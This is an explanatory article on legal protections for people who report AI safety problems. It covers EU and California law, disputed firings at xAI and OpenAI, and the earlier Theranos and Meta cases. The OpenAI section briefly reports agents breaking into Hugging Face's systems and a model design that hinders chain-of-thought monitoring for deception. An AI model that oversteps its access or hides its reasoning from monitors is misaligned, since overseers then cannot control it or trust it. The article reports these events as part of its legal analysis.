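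According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days and saying within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It has also committed to giving feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. It praises these arrangements, though it advised on the drafting of the tool's policies and says it cannot verify how they work in practice.

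The Commission has a separate complaints tool that anyone can use, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that it is not anonymous and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for complaints about those duties. A member of the public who suspects that a safety evaluation was worthless can report this through neither channel, so the AI Office depends on insiders and business customers to report such problems.

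The tool invites more kinds of reports than the directive protects. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they breach the AI Act, but the directive protects only reports about breaches. An employee who reported in good faith a serious danger that no rule addresses would depend mainly on her anonymity, and if she were dismissed, she could discover that the directive did not cover her.

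No official figures on the tool's use appear to be public. The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on the reports their own authorities receive, but that duty does not cover the AI Office.

### A researcher in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A San Francisco developer that sells in Europe must meet Article 55, and it can breach that article through an evaluation done entirely in California. Its employees there are the people most likely to know about the breach.

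AIWI says that people whose contracts fall outside EU law may use the AI Office's tool but will not receive the EU's protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch read the directive a little more broadly, as covering both people based in the EU under a foreign contract and people based elsewhere under an EU employment contract. A Californian on a year's posting to Paris would qualify, and an engineer who lives in San Francisco but works for an Irish subsidiary under an Irish contract might. Citizenship makes no difference, so a French citizen with an ordinary Californian job would not qualify.

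Koch founded AIWI, so these two readings are not independent. The directive has no article on its territorial reach. An employee in San Francisco could argue that it protects "persons working in the private or public sector" without specifying a location, and that Article 87 would achieve little if it excluded the people who build most frontier models. The argument is attractive as policy but legally weak, because the directive requires member states to change their own laws. Neither the directive nor anything else obliges a California court to apply Irish employment law to a dismissal in California.

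Californian law does not protect her either. Section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches of federal, state or local law, and the AI Act is none of these. A court might also doubt that a European body counts as "a government or law enforcement agency". SB 53 does not protect reports to the AI Office, which is not among its external recipients. If she sends the leaked test items to the AI Office, she cannot rely on the federal immunity for trade secrets, which covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials and to attorneys. The company could therefore fire her for accurately reporting a breach, and might also sue her.

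AIWI suggests that some American insiders could gain protection by reporting separately to the SEC if the company had materially misled its shareholders. For many safety researchers, California's Attorney General would be a better choice. The same contaminated test may breach both Article 55 and the Transparency Act. If the researcher is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that it breaches the Transparency Act, section 1107.1 protects her report to the Attorney General. It would not clearly protect a second report to the AI Office. If the company fired her after learning of both reports, it could claim that it had objected only to her disclosing its secrets to a foreign regulator.

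She can still report to the AI Office anonymously, and AIWI thinks the office's expertise and powers are good reasons to do so. But, as with SB 53's internal channel, the content of her report may identify her. If only four people knew about the leak and the AI Office asks the company whether the items in its deception test appeared in the training data, managers will have only those four to suspect. Officials could make her harder to identify by asking for the contamination checks on every evaluation the company ran.

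## Two disputed dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI fired Devin Kim, an engineer who had been testing its chatbot, Grok, for racial and political bias. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who worked on AI safety. All four believe they lost their jobs for pressing safety concerns. Kim has sued, and OpenAI has publicly denied retaliating against the other three. No court has decided what happened at either company, so most of what the public knows comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

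### Kim's account

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built software that it used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead a team under Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, describes the warnings he says he gave:

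- In December 2024 he told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company was putting too few resources into safety.
- In January 2025 he warned both men that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons.
- In June 2025 he and Hendrycks began to study Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. He told Ba that the model was biased.
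- In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests of biological risk to Keiran Paster, who led a research team. Later that month, after Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", he moved to the safety team full time.
- In August 2025 he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model, and Ba received a copy. He presented the findings to the head of legal, Lily Lim, and later to Elon Musk.

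Kim says that Ba responded to such concerns with remarks like "AI safety is useless". On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the project. Kim says Musk told him that when Musk asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, Ba could not.

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, according to Kim, Ba took him to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and told him they should part ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba made Kim end the call and fired him. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba again that night and that Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing.

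Kim's allegation about Grok Code 1 comes closest to a false safety claim. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented "aspects of the model" to avoid testing that EU rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Financial Express reported this as misrepresenting metrics to avoid a required audit, which is more specific than what Kim alleges. Kim's lawyers do not identify the EU rule, what Ba misstated or who received the misstatement. They also do not list the episode among the disclosures for which they say xAI punished Kim. His claim does not depend on the episode, though it may help him show that Ba disliked testing.

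Kim might have had no protection if he had reported the episode. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not cover breaches of European law. The EU's whistleblower directive did not yet cover the AI Act itself, and Kim worked in Palo Alto, outside the EU.

xAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, did not immediately respond to the suit, according to a Reuters report, The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Neither company appears to have replied in public since then, and the press does not appear to have reported any ruling by early December. Ba had already left xAI in February to return to academia, according to Financial Express.

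A court will have to weigh Kim's interests as well as his evidence. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned share listing, when bad publicity could do the company the most harm. His most important witness is likely to be Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had named Kim its president the week before. xAI's lawyers would probably mention both facts to a jury, although neither makes Kim's account untrue.

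### The laws Kim relies on

SB 53 cannot help Kim, because Governor Newsom signed it two weeks after Kim's dismissal and it took effect the following January. Kim's main claim is under section 1102.5, which protects reports made inside a company as well as reports to the government. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* suggests that a ruling for Kim could strengthen this protection for people who raise safety concerns internally first.

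Musk and Ba had authority over Kim, and Lim could presumably investigate a legal problem, so all three probably qualify as recipients. Hendrycks may not, because as an outside adviser he might have no authority over Kim and might not count as a fellow employee. This makes little difference to Kim, who also told the others, but it could matter to someone who told only a consultant.

xAI could not defeat the claim by showing that its leaders already knew about the bias. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation that the employer already knows about.

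Kim also needs to show that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking the law. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cite several laws, some more helpful to him than others. One is a federal ban on distributing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The relevant part applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to use the instructions for a violent federal crime. Kim feared that Grok might give such instructions to dangerous people, but a general fear is much weaker than knowledge of what a particular user intends.

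Another is section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, which declares that nobody should suffer discrimination through AI and that the technology needs "proactive guardrails". The words his lawyers quote read like a statement of policy, and xAI can argue that a company cannot violate one.

His consumer-protection argument looks stronger. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits a company from claiming that a product has qualities it lacks, and the state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices. Kim says he believed xAI was telling consumers that Grok was safe, unbiased and accurate when it was not. If the company made such claims after receiving his August report, the case would resemble version A of the hypothetical, in which managers publish a safety claim they know is unsound. But his lawyers do not quote a specific claim that xAI made to consumers,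 and he will probably need one.

SB 53 might have helped him less than expected. From July 2025 he collected data on catastrophic risks for the safety team, so he would probably have been a covered employee. His warnings about biological weapons might have qualified as reports of a specific and substantial danger. But Ba fired him just after he circulated a report about racial bias, which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. He would still have needed section 1102.5 for that disclosure.

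### How an employee proves retaliation in California

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for complaining. Courts therefore need a rule for choosing between the employer's and the employee's explanations of a dismissal, and that rule can determine the outcome.

For years, some courts applied a three-step test borrowed from discrimination law to section 1102.5 claims. The employee presented evidence that suggested retaliation, the employer offered a legitimate reason, and the employee then had to prove the reason was a pretext. An employee could lose if the employer's reason was genuine, even if the employer had also wanted to punish her.

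The California Supreme Court rejected this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, had reported that his supervisor told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy them back from a shop. PPG later fired him, saying he had missed his sales targets. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the firing. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. SB 53 later adopted the same test.

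California judges tell jurors that clear and convincing evidence must make a fact "highly probable". Suppose jurors conclude that Kim's project was running late and that Ba also wanted to stop the presentation. Under the older test, Kim might lose because the delay was real. Under section 1102.6, he would have shown that his reports contributed to his firing, and xAI would have to show it was highly probable that Ba would have fired him over the delay alone. A July warning about missed deadlines would help the company much more than an explanation its lawyers wrote after the lawsuit.

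The timing helps Kim, since Ba fired him one working day after he briefed Musk and in the week of the planned demonstration. The reason he says Ba gave, "not working out," also helps him. If the safety project consisted largely of preparing and presenting protected reports, that reason might connect the reports to the dismissal. xAI could answer that Ba meant the quality of the work. It could also point out that Kim had complained since December 2024 without being fired, which makes it less clear that his complaints caused the dismissal.

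Kim's evidence that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal is valuable but second-hand. Hendrycks would have to testify about what Ba told him, and Ba may remember the conversation differently. The alleged remarks about AI safety would show Ba's attitude, but a supervisor can despise safety research and still fire a researcher for another reason.

Kim's lawyers have added claims with different rules of proof. Under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, courts presume retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of that conduct, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Kim's written report and his meeting with Musk both took place within the 90 days before his dismissal. His claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy is harder to prove, because he must show that the forbidden motive was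 a substantial reason for the dismissal.

Employers with good records of real misconduct can meet the heavy burden of section 1102.6 and win. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court upheld judgment for a county that had released a probationary employee. The county had shown that it would have released her anyway because it considered her insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest.

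Kim wants compensation for lost pay and distress, and punitive damages. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He does not ask the court to make xAI retest Grok. A jury could find for him without deciding whether Grok was biased, because it would only need to find that he had reasonable cause to believe his reports disclosed a violation of law. The suit could make internal evaluations public as evidence, but the jury would not rule on their quality.

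### Arbitration clauses

Internal evaluations are much less likely to become public if the case goes to arbitration. Many American employers require new staff to agree that an arbitrator, rather than a judge and jury, will resolve any dispute. An arbitrator should apply the same burden of proof, but the hearing is private and the employee can rarely appeal.

Kim's lawyers have asked for a jury trial and do not mention an arbitration agreement. If he signed one, xAI could ask the court to enforce it. The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce such agreements, and in 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from making them a condition of employment. Sarbanes-Oxley bans forced arbitration of claims brought under it, but Kim makes no such claim, and xAI was privately held when it fired him.

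A case at SpaceX shows how narrow the exceptions to arbitration agreements are. SpaceX fired eight engineers in 2022 after they wrote an open letter criticising Musk's sexually charged posts. All eight had signed arbitration agreements. On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that they could stay in open court, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*. They won because a 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault avoid arbitration.

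The judges applied this exception generously. *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* (Varona, 2026) reported that the engineers did not have to "adequately allege" harassment to use it. In July a federal judge in California had been stricter, sending a former Tencent employee to arbitration because the behaviour she had complained about was not severe or sexual enough, according to *Tech Company Gets Sex Bias Suit Kicked To Arbitration* (Elletson, 2026). Even the generous reading would not help a researcher who complains about a contaminated safety test. S. 1792 would give her an exception, but SB 53 does not.

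Disputes over where a case should be heard can also last longer than most people can wait. The SpaceX engineers sued in June 2024, and nearly two and a half years later no court had tested their allegations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had been lead authors on a widely read paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. People can read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive them. If a new design moves more of it into a form that nobody can read, tests for deception lose one of their best sources of evidence.

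OpenAI had recent reason to value such evidence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak says he was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report in late August. In September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a design that made its reasoning harder to monitor.

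OpenAI treated that article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. It fired them on 1 October.

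California generally prohibits employers from asking to see employees' private messages and accounts. But section 980 of the Labor Code allows a request if the employer reasonably believes the material is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, so OpenAI's requests may have been lawful. Such a search can still expose a whistleblower who has done nothing wrong, because a phone that holds messages to a journalist may also hold some to the Attorney General.

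OpenAI at first told the Wall Street Journal in a short statement that three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who published it the next day.

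In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers denied giving The Information its story or mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. They said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded the scope of their jobs. According to their account, quoted in Financial Express, Balesni's work was to seek commitments across companies to keep models monitorable. They said he had checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and had the support of board members and executives. The researchers also called the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and said the company had developed internal policies as it went along. They worried that their abrupt dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak.

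OpenAI replied on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They called critical debate about safety a daily and essential part of the company's work, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. They did not describe the further breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

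Korbak said the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

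Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. According to Financial Express, she explained that she had received access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not, and the inbox stayed mixed with her own on her phone. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

The two sides do agree on some things. OpenAI fired all three, it gave the handling of information as the reason, and its staff may work with outside safety organisations in at least some circumstances. Wang accepts that she opened the email. The disagreements are about the rest:

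| Matter | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Their safety work and advocacy | Mishandling of sensitive information and a wider breach of trust |
| Contacts with outsiders | Within their jobs | Mishandled information outside established procedures |
| The rules | Unclear, and still developing during the Hugging Face investigation | Clear policies |
| The article about Astra | None of them was the source | No public finding about the source |
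| Wang's access to the inbox | An accident that she reported at once | No public details |

Both accounts may be incomplete without either being dishonest. Korbak could be accurately reporting everything OpenAI told him, and OpenAI could have found something else that it did not tell him. A company can also find a real breach and punish it far more severely because the employee has been a nuisance.

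Some of the circumstantial evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and that he was glad it let him say so. Wang had signed a petition asking the government to slow AI development. OpenAI had apparently tolerated both, which makes it less likely that criticism alone led to the dismissals. The company also had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal reports that weeks before the dismissals, authorities had arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

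Other evidence favours the researchers. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI fired him a few weeks after it released a model with that problem. In its note, OpenAI also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, she made one and reported it straight away. Whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on the breach it has not described.

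Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the dismissals drew lawmakers' attention. The press does not appear to have reported a lawsuit by any of the three or an official inquiry into their treatment. The lack of a lawsuit means little so far, since Kim waited almost nine months to file his.

### How SB 53 might apply to the three

California employers can normally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Even if OpenAI's rules were vague and the dismissals harsh, the researchers would need to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the decision to fire them.

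Unlike Kim, they worked under SB 53. Korbak's work on monitoring gives him a good argument that he was responsible for assessing the risk that a model would deceive its developer, which would make him a covered employee. Balesni could argue the same. Wang's claim to coverage is less certain because public accounts describe her role in recruiting and safety campaigns more fully than her formal duties.

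Their disclosures most likely to be protected are the warnings they gave inside the company. SB 53 covers disclosures to a manager with authority over Korbak, even though warning managers about risk was part of his job. But the content of the warnings would also have to qualify. "We are losing the ability to monitor our models" describes a loss of knowledge, much as a report of a contaminated test would. It might reveal a violation if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to keep its models monitorable, or had misled the public about how well it could monitor them. Otherwise, Korbak would need reasonable cause to believe that the change created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

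If he met that requirement and showed that his warnings contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. It would need to produce the policy he violated, the messages that violated it, and ideally examples of employees who had never complained about safety but were fired for similar conduct. This might not be difficult if the policy was as clear as the company says, but it would be much harder if managers were inventing the rules during the investigation, as the researchers say.

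The public evidence cannot show which of these is true. Turner, Scorah and Koch, who support AI whistleblowers, write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. This fairly describes how the dismissals looked to outsiders, but a company can agree to share information through an approved process and still object when an employee decides alone what to send. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that happened.

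### Telling an outside evaluator

METR's staff would understand a contaminated safety test far better than most government lawyers would, so they are an obvious choice for a researcher who wants her suspicion checked. However, none of the three laws would clearly protect her for telling them.

SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient. Section 1102.5 does not cover disclosures to METR either, because METR is not a government agency and its staff do not work for the developer. An individual outside researcher such as Greenblatt has an even weaker claim to be a recipient.

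S. 1792 might protect slightly more reports, because it would cover a report to a colleague who the employee reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. Korbak could argue that METR's investigators filled this role, since OpenAI had brought them in to find out what had gone wrong. But METR is an independent organisation, so a court would probably hesitate to call its investigators OpenAI colleagues. The argument would fail for a report to an outside researcher whom the company had not invited.

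The EU directive allows a company to appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer in Dublin appointed METR, an employee's report to METR would count as an internal report. Without that appointment, the report would go to neither the company nor a public authority. The directive's protection for public disclosures would not obviously cover it either, because a private message to one expert does not make information public.

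Korbak has said that talking to METR was his job. Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports that employees make as part of their duties. The directive protects people who learn of breaches through their work and does not exclude those whose job is to find them. But both laws protect a report only if its recipient qualifies. An instruction to talk to METR would be good evidence that Korbak had not broken OpenAI's rules by doing so, but it would not make the conversation a protected disclosure.

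This produces an odd result in version A, where the managers know that a published claim about deception rests on a worthless test. Suppose METR asks about the test and the researcher hears the managers repeat the claim. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may cover private statements too, so she could report to the Attorney General that the company had misled METR. But SB 53 would not protect her if she wrote to METR herself to correct the claim.

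There are reasonable arguments for leaving evaluators off the lists. A public authority has legal duties to protect the secrets it receives, while an outside researcher may have only a private agreement, or none. Developers might also give fewer evaluators access if any employee could send them any document. But these arguments are weaker when an evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement and received access to the model. A legislature could protect reports to that evaluator about the work it was there to examine, without protecting messages to everyone in the field.

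A developer could also settle much of this without new legislation. The OpenAI researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule might let staff answer an evaluator's technical questions and correct false statements, while requiring approval before they share model designs. It would protect employees from guessing wrongly about what is allowed and give the company better evidence when someone had broken the rule. Mowshowitz thinks clear and sensible rules will be an early test of whether OpenAI meant its reassurances.

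### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers for feedback. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo warning that the company was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He gave the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and he says human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

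According to the same post, Aschenbrenner recalls OpenAI telling him that he would have been warned rather than dismissed if he had not written the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's memory is accurate, he had unusually direct evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. Under section 1102.6 he would not have had to show that the leak allegation was false, because a report can contribute to a dismissal alongside a genuine breach. He would first, however, have had to show that the memo was a protected disclosure. The board was a suitable recipient, but poor protection against spies was not clearly a violation of any law in 2024, so he might have lost even if he proved why OpenAI fired him.

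S. 1792 would directly address that problem by protecting reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would offer less protection to Korbak and Balesni, whose concern was whether people could still monitor the models. They would have to connect that concern to a violation of federal law or to a danger that OpenAI had failed to address.

The earlier dispute may also explain why OpenAI has disclosed so little about the recent one. Mowshowitz suggests that giving Aschenbrenner an explicit reason made the company look worse. Silence is a sensible precaution for an employer that expects a lawsuit, but OpenAI could not stay silent for long in court. If any of the three could show that a protected disclosure had contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to state and prove its other reasons.

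## Earlier disclosures of flawed internal research at Theranos and Meta

No court or regulator has yet decided whether the safety concerns raised at xAI and OpenAI were justified. Regulators did reach a decision in the older case of Theranos, a blood-testing company, where federal inspectors examined the laboratory after two junior employees complained that its tests were unreliable. Employees at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disclosed research that the company had kept to itself, but no agency was responsible for inspecting that research.

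### What Cheung and Shultz saw at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. The company's own device, the Edison, never ran more than twelve kinds of test on patients. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines while telling investors that it used only its own. It began testing customers of Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), the prosecution's brief in Holmes's appeal, states that Theranos had not by then validated any test for patients on any version of its device.

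Erika Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory straight from college and tested patients' samples from October 2013 to April 2014. For quality control, she ran a sample of known concentration on the Edison device before testing patients' blood and checked whether the result fell within an acceptable range. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) recounts her testimony that about one in four of these checks failed, across many kinds of test.

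The laboratory was not supposed to use a device for patients after it had failed. This did not reassure Cheung, because switching devices did not fix the problem. If each device has an independent one-in-four chance of failing, a technician who tries two will get at least one pass about 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²), so that pass shows very little about whether the next patient's result will be right.

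Laboratories must also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends samples and compares each laboratory's results with those of others. Theranos ran these samples on other companies' machines, although it ran patients' samples for some of the same tests on the Edison, so its scores did not measure the Edison's accuracy. Mark Pandori, one of its laboratory directors, testified that the two kinds of machine gave results on the same tests that differed enough to make him doubt the Edison. In a complaint to regulators, an employee accused Theranos of not reporting results that raised such doubts, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*.

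Tyler Shultz, another employee, was the grandson of George Shultz, a former Secretary of State who sat on the Theranos board. He and Cheung both raised the quality-control failures with Holmes in early 2014, according to Colthurst and colleagues. Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes' Guilty Verdict* (2022) recounts that Theranos's president, Ramesh Balwani, answered Shultz's email to Holmes with a "blistering" reply that belittled his grasp of basic mathematics, and that Shultz resigned the next day.

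That year, Shultz also complained under an alias to the New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme that Theranos took part in. He told them that the company doctored research and ignored failed checks, according to Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016). He warned his grandfather as well, and their relationship suffered. He later became a key source for the Wall Street Journal's 2015 investigation. Cheung has said publicly that she wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in 2015.

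Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at the time, was also worried and told Holmes and Balwani so. He resigned in November 2014 because he felt under pressure to vouch for results he did not trust.

By May 2015, Balwani had told Holmes that Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff were probably the reporter's sources. Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits, and at her trial she admitted being "aggressive" and said she regretted it. All three had already left the company, so a law against unfair dismissal would have done little for them, and they needed protection from being sued. The federal trade-secret immunity did not exist until 2016, and it does not cover talking to a newspaper.

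### What the inspectors established

The laboratory's previous inspection was in December 2013, a few months before the warnings to Holmes, according to Nusca (2016) in Fortune. Prosecutors say Holmes deceived regulators that year by leading them on a route that passed only other companies' machines. If so, officials with full legal powers toured the building without learning about Theranos's own device.

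The Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which supervises blood-testing laboratories under a 1988 law, next inspected Theranos without notice in August and September 2015. CMS finished its work on site on 20 November and received the last important records on 23 December.

CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, calls the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey". Laboratories normally have a routine inspection about every two years, so CMS would probably have come around then anyway. The complaint's contribution was to tell the inspectors what to look for when they arrived. They found a good deal of it:

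- In October 2014, 29% of the quality-control checks on Edison devices fell outside the range that Theranos itself considered acceptable, according to BioSpace's *Federal Health Regulators Release Lightly Redacted Theranos Report with More Details*. That is close to Cheung's one in four, although she had left six months earlier.
- The laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, which covers all of Cheung's time there. Theranos answered that it had run checks before that date. CMS replied that the company had not explained how it decided how many to run, how often, or what counted as a pass.
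- The laboratory went on reporting patients' results after quality control had failed.
- In one round of proficiency testing in 2014, four of the laboratory's five results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage, were unacceptable by comparison with all participants' results. CMS thought the laboratory had worked out its own acceptable range from the wrong data.

The troponin results came from a Siemens machine, so the problems went beyond the Edison. The most serious finding was "immediate jeopardy", which means that a laboratory's failings have caused serious harm or are likely to cause it at any time. CMS based it on haematology, the study of blood, where the faults it cited also largely involved conventional machines. Fortune (2016) reported that, over six months, 81 patients received haematology results without adequate quality control. Theranos replied that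 the finding did not apply to the whole laboratory, that it had already corrected many of the problems, and that CMS had made no finding of "cheating" in proficiency tests.

CMS had shown that the laboratory broke the rules, but, as Holmes's lawyers later pointed out, it had not measured how accurate the Edison was. Kingshuk Das, whom Theranos hired as laboratory director to respond to CMS, assessed its accuracy using the validation reports, two years of quality-control data and the distribution of patients' results. Some errors were obvious without statistics, such as prostate results reported for women that should appear only in men. Das concluded that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use" and that every result it had produced might be wrong.

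Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice rather than the device. But in March 2016, Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 patient results that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, which Das testified was required by federal regulations. CMS later revoked the laboratory's certificate, according to RAPS's *Democrats Tell FDA, CMS to Hand Over Theranos Data*. Juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not patients, and Balwani of defrauding both. At her trial, Holmes conceded that the CMS report confirmed what Cheung and Shultz had told her about quality control.

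Cheung and Shultz knew which device was failing and which records would show it, but they could not make Theranos open its files, reanalyse two years of data or withdraw any results. CMS could require all of this under a law that was already more than 25 years old. Inspectors who visited in 2013 without the whistleblowers' information had apparently missed the problem. The process was slow, and Theranos kept using the Edison on patients until July 2015, more than a year after Shultz's complaint to New York.

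### Research that Meta kept to itself

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September, and shared them with the SEC and Congress. On 5 October she testified before a Senate subcommittee. The securities whistleblower laws covered her complaints to the SEC because she argued in them that the company had misled investors with public statements that its own research contradicted.

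The best-known documents were about Instagram. Facebook's researchers had asked teenagers how the app affected them, and wrote on one slide that it made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure described girls who already had such problems, that many teenagers said Instagram helped them, and that such surveys could not show what caused the harm.

State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and in October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court over harm to young users. The SEC does not appear to have brought a public case over Haugen's complaints.

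Six current and former Meta employees alleged in AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) that, after Haugen left and following the scrutiny of 2021, Meta had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research. They said the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about the effects of virtual reality products on young users.

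Two of the Meta whistleblowers testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. Jason Sattizahn had worked at Meta for six years until 2024, and Cayce Savage had led research on youth safety in virtual reality. In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, senators cited the whistleblowers' exhibits and alleged that Meta used attorney-client privilege to conceal research and required staff to destroy data. They also wrote that some subjects went unstudied, including which harms young people faced in virtual reality, and that researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

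Meta called the claims at the hearing "nonsense" and said they were based on documents picked to create a false story. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, denied that the story was false. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, described Meta's response to the allegation that it had erased data on child grooming as "dishonest, at best".

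Both sides could be right about the 180 studies, because Meta could have approved them and still stopped its researchers from asking the most awkward questions. The total does not show what Meta refused or rewrote. Deleting data can also have an innocent explanation, since federal privacy law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. An outsider would need the deletion instructions, and the reasons people gave for them at the time, to tell whether the purpose was to comply with the law or to conceal the data.

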